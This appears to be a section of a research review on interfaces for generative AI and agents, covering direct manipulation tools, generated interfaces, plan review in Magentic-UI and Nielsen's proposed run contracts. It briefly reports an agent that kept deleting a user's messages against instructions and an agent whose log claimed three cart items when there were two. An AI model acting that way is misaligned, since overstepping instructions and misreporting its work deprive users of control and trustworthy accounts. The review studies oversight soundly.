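DirectGPT (2024) was an early attempt to bring direct manipulation to language models. Park and colleagues describe it as translating the user's direct manipulations into a prompt, while Shen and colleagues describe it as adding the user's actions to the instruction. This should give users more control over what changes, but they have to do the pointing themselves.

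Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Instruments*, wanted to extend this idea to more kinds of work. They turned prompts into objects that users can keep, combine and apply to different pictures, and built four examples:

- **Fragments** split a prompt into cards, such as "content: castle" and "style: illustration". Changing a card produces a new picture.
- **Generative containers** show four variations at once. A user can drag in a drawing of a bird and ask for different types of bird in the same style.
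- **Transformative lenses** are frames with their own prompts. If a user places one over the bird and asks for a forest, the model builds a forest around it.
- **Fillable brushes** pick up a style from one picture and apply it to part of another. The user only has to brush roughly over the part, because software finds its edges.

A brush adds the place where the user painted and a sample of the style to a text prompt, so the user doesn't have to describe either. Fragments mostly add words, which the AI model supplies and the user chooses.

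Twelve people who used generative AI every week tried the tools in one-hour sessions. They began with ordinary chat, then used each tool for two or three tasks, such as generating an image and changing its style. For each tool, they named one advantage and one drawback compared with chat. All 12 valued being able to select what should change. Fragments also let people see how the model had divided their request, and one participant used them to guess where the model had misunderstood.

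The researchers coded 156 comments. Of the 48 critical ones, 28 concerned faults in the prototypes and 20 concerned the approach itself. One person felt that the tools required many actions where chat required only typing, and another wrote, "It's faster to get exactly what I want with prompting". With the tools, users have to do more of the work themselves by choosing, dragging and arranging.

The study shows what people liked, but it didn't measure whether they finished sooner or made better pictures. Everyone used chat first and then the tools in the same order, so practice may have helped the later tools.

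The tools mainly restore control over which part of a picture changes, and are weaker at letting users undo changes. When a user removes a lens, the system generates the picture again, and the result always differs slightly from the original. One participant complained that new edits wiped out old ones. The tools resemble direct manipulation but lack one of its main safeguards, the reversible actions that Shneiderman's definition required.

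### An interface made for the request

In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model build a small application in response to each request. Someone who asks how to learn the piano might get a practice tool with feedback instead of a page of advice.

The model first writes a list of what the application should do. It then maps the screens and the routes between them, specifies how each part responds to clicks, and writes the code for a web page. A language model also writes scoring criteria for that request and uses them to judge several versions. The system revises the best one until it scores at least 90 out of 100 or has gone through five rounds.

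The researchers tested this on 100 requests written by Claude 3.7, and three people compared each pair of answers. They also asked 76 people to each provide five of their typical requests and compare the answers.

| Test | Preferred the generated interface | Tie | Preferred chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test requests, against Claude 3.7 chat | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| Test requests, against GPT-4o chat | 69% | 1% | 30% |
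| Participants' own requests | 50.8% | 8.2% | 41.1% |

The first row overstates the generated interface's advantage because the researchers removed everything beyond plain text, such as small web pages, from 26% of Claude's answers to make the chat answers comparable. The last row is the best guide to ordinary use, and it shows only a modest preference. People preferred the generated interface for about 94% of data analysis requests but only half of those about advanced AI and machine learning, where a written explanation often worked just as well.

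This design adds controls to the answer, so the user can explore it without writing another prompt. Unlike the brush, it adds nothing to the first prompt. Users have some control over what they see, but not over how the model built the application. They may also wait several minutes and then have to learn an unfamiliar interface. If each request produces a new layout, nobody can build the habits that made vi feel direct to its expert.

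Generated interfaces could make answers easier or harder to verify. A chart with adjustable inputs might help someone notice that a forecast makes no sense. But people in the study found the generated interfaces more professional and credible, even when they thought both answers were reasonable. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished appearance could make users too confident in false information. They measured which answer people preferred but did not test whether people could tell when an answer was wrong.

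### Showing how the system read the request

Park and colleagues' system addresses misunderstandings more directly by showing app designers how the model interpreted their requests. The researchers analyzed 907 pieces of prompting advice and examples from six design services and sorted the information designers provide into four levels, from the product's purpose down to individual buttons.

A designer can fill in a form with these levels or write a prompt that the system sorts into them. If the designer says the app is for elderly people, the system may suggest larger type and stronger contrast. If the designer asks for a screen that is "minimalist" and "information-dense", the system points out the conflict. After producing the screen, it lists the choices the model made, including those the designer never asked for. For example, it might show that the model turned "playful" into bright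 gradients and rounded corners.

In Shen and colleagues' terms, the form adds more precise wording before generation, and the list of choices gives the designer something to edit afterwards. When the designer changes a choice, the system sends the model the old code and tells it what to change and what to keep.

The 14 practitioners used this system and a chat interface with the same underlying generator. They made at least three rounds of changes in each task and rated both systems from 1 to 7. These are some of the average ratings:

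| What participants rated | Chat | Park and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing what they wanted | 4.64 | 5.93 |
| Understanding the result | 3.86 | 5.93 |
| Making changes | 3.71 | 6.00 |
| Reaching their goal | 4.86 | 5.64 |

Participants found the work much easier to understand and change, but the smallest improvement was in reaching the goal, as they felt only somewhat closer to the screen they wanted. Nobody compared the finished screens, so the ratings can't show whether the designs were better.

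The system is meant to make changes more predictable and results easier to verify. Changes are still not fully predictable, because the model regenerates the whole component and sometimes alters parts it should have kept. Verification is also limited. Another model, GPT-5, generates the list of choices from the code and a screenshot. If the list says the buttons are purple, the designer can check that by looking, but GPT-5's explanation of why they are purple is an inference, and one participant asked what evidence there was for such explanations.

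The designer also has more to learn and read. Some participants struggled to tell "design style" from "visual mood", though the confusion usually passed after one or two rounds. Others found that the form lost some of the nuance in long descriptions.

### Sharing the plan with an agent

Magentic-UI applies a similar idea to agents, whose mistakes can affect other people's computers. After the user states a task, the agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists the steps of its plan in plain language. If the user asks for a new laptop charger, the plan might be to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger can change that step before the agent carries out the plan.

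Once the user accepts the plan, the agent starts work in a browser that both of them can see. The user can pause the agent, click on something and hand the browser back. The agent can ask for help when it gets stuck, and it asks for approval before risky actions. Its developers marked some actions, such as uploading a file, as always irreversible, and others, such as scrolling, as never irreversible. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

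The interface covers three of the four parts of control. Users can choose the means by editing the plan, intervene through the shared browser, and use approvals to limit what the agent may do alone. Support for reversing actions is weaker, and four participants asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. The plan also makes the agent more predictable, and users can check the record of its actions. In Shen and colleagues' terms, users add to the prompt by editing the plan before the work starts and by clicking for themselves during it.

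Mozannar and colleagues tested how much human help improves an agent's performance on 162 general assistant tasks, with a language model playing the user. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with the simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10% of them. However, the simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each task, which real users rarely have. It also supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks, when the agent had none. A simulated user without the plan, running on a stronger model than the agent's, raised the completion rate to 42.6%.

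The 12 real participants often edited plans to add their own preferences, and many thought the agent followed the plans faithfully. They disagreed about how often it should interrupt them. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to put something in a shopping cart, and three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had just asked for. Others wanted the agent to ask more questions. One said that watching it constantly "defeats the whole purpose". Most found the system easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it frequently.

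### Nielsen's three layers

Nielsen brought several of these ideas together in his March 2026 restatement, which proposes an interface with three layers:

1. **Stating intent.** The user says what they want by speaking, typing or showing something. The system may also suggest a request based on the user's calendar or habits.
2. **Reviewing the plan.** Before high-stakes actions, the system shows what it intends to do and where its information comes from, and asks for consent.
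3. **Direct editing.** The user makes detailed corrections by hand or takes over in an emergency.

Suppose a choir's secretary uses the first layer to ask an agent to book a hall and invite the choir's 80 members to a concert. In the second layer, she sees that the agent has chosen a hall with no piano and asks for another. In the third, she fixes a clumsy sentence in the invitation herself, which is quicker than describing the problem.

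For long jobs, Nielsen adds a "run contract", which the agent presents before it starts. The contract gives the expected time, a cost limit, what counts as done, and firm boundaries, such as not emailing anyone outside the organization. Afterwards, the agent provides a receipt that lists what it changed, which systems it used, what it assumed, and what the user can still undo.

The contract should make the agent more predictable and easier to limit, and the receipt should make its work easier to verify and its mistakes easier to reverse, but the user has to read both. Nielsen reports no tests of the layers, the contract or the receipt, so they are proposals.

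Existing research suggests that both documents could also fail. A contract term such as "no outside emails" is only another instruction unless software enforces it, as one researcher discovered when her agent kept deleting her messages. A receipt can be wrong if the agent writes it. In one Magentic-UI session, the agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. A receipt based on the store's records would have shown the mistake.

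Nielsen also predicts that prompts will eventually disappear and users will rely on direct manipulation instead. They would explore a map of possible results, or drag a wall in a floor plan and let the system infer that they want more open space. But a system can misinterpret an action as badly as it can misinterpret a sentence. Someone might move a wall only to make room for a sofa, and the system might rearrange the rest of the house in response.

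### Whether plan review brings the work back

With all of these designs, users still have to do some of the thinking they wanted to delegate. This objection is most serious for plans, because someone who has to check whether every step is right might as well have written the steps.

Reviewing a plan is usually little work when the task is short. Magentic-UI's plans had a median length of two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks. Reviewing a plan also takes less effort than doing the task, because the user can spot a bad step without having to come up with a good one. One participant found editing the agent's plan easier than making one.

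Reading a plan is worthwhile when mistakes are common or serious. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose reading takes one minute, an unnoticed mistake wastes 15 minutes later, and readers notice half of the wrong plans. If one plan in five is wrong, reading saves 1.5 minutes on average, half a minute more than it takes. If one in 50 is wrong, reading saves only nine seconds on average, much less than the minute it takes. But if a wrong plan could send an embarrassing email to 80 people, reading is worth the minute even when mistakes are rare.

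This supports Nielsen's advice to slow users down only for serious actions and to give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. Magentic-UI also lets users save a plan and rerun it, so someone who books the same shuttle every week can review the plan once.

A harder problem is that a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, checked the results 12 people got with Magentic-UI. These appear to be the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues describe, since the tasks and several quoted comments match. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year, and ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. Another task asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe website. Five of ten attempts failed, mostly because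 the agent didn't scroll down to see more recipes.

Nobody could have found the scrolling mistake by reading the plan. The record of the agent's actions might have revealed it, but participants found that record long and repetitive. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished task to another 12 people, who judged whether the agent's answer was right. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's approach was reasonable. Seeing a sensible process can therefore make people less likely to notice a bad result.

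For the last study, also with 12 people, they built an interface that states the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the times varied). Their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to estimate the size of these effects precisely.

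The objection is partly right. Reading every step of a plan brings back some of the work without catching many of the errors. Review is more useful when it highlights decisions only the user can make, such as which website to trust or whether the family qualifies for a discount. Some of those decisions come up only after the work starts. Participants often changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer while the agent was running, so they also needed to be able to change the plan mid-run.
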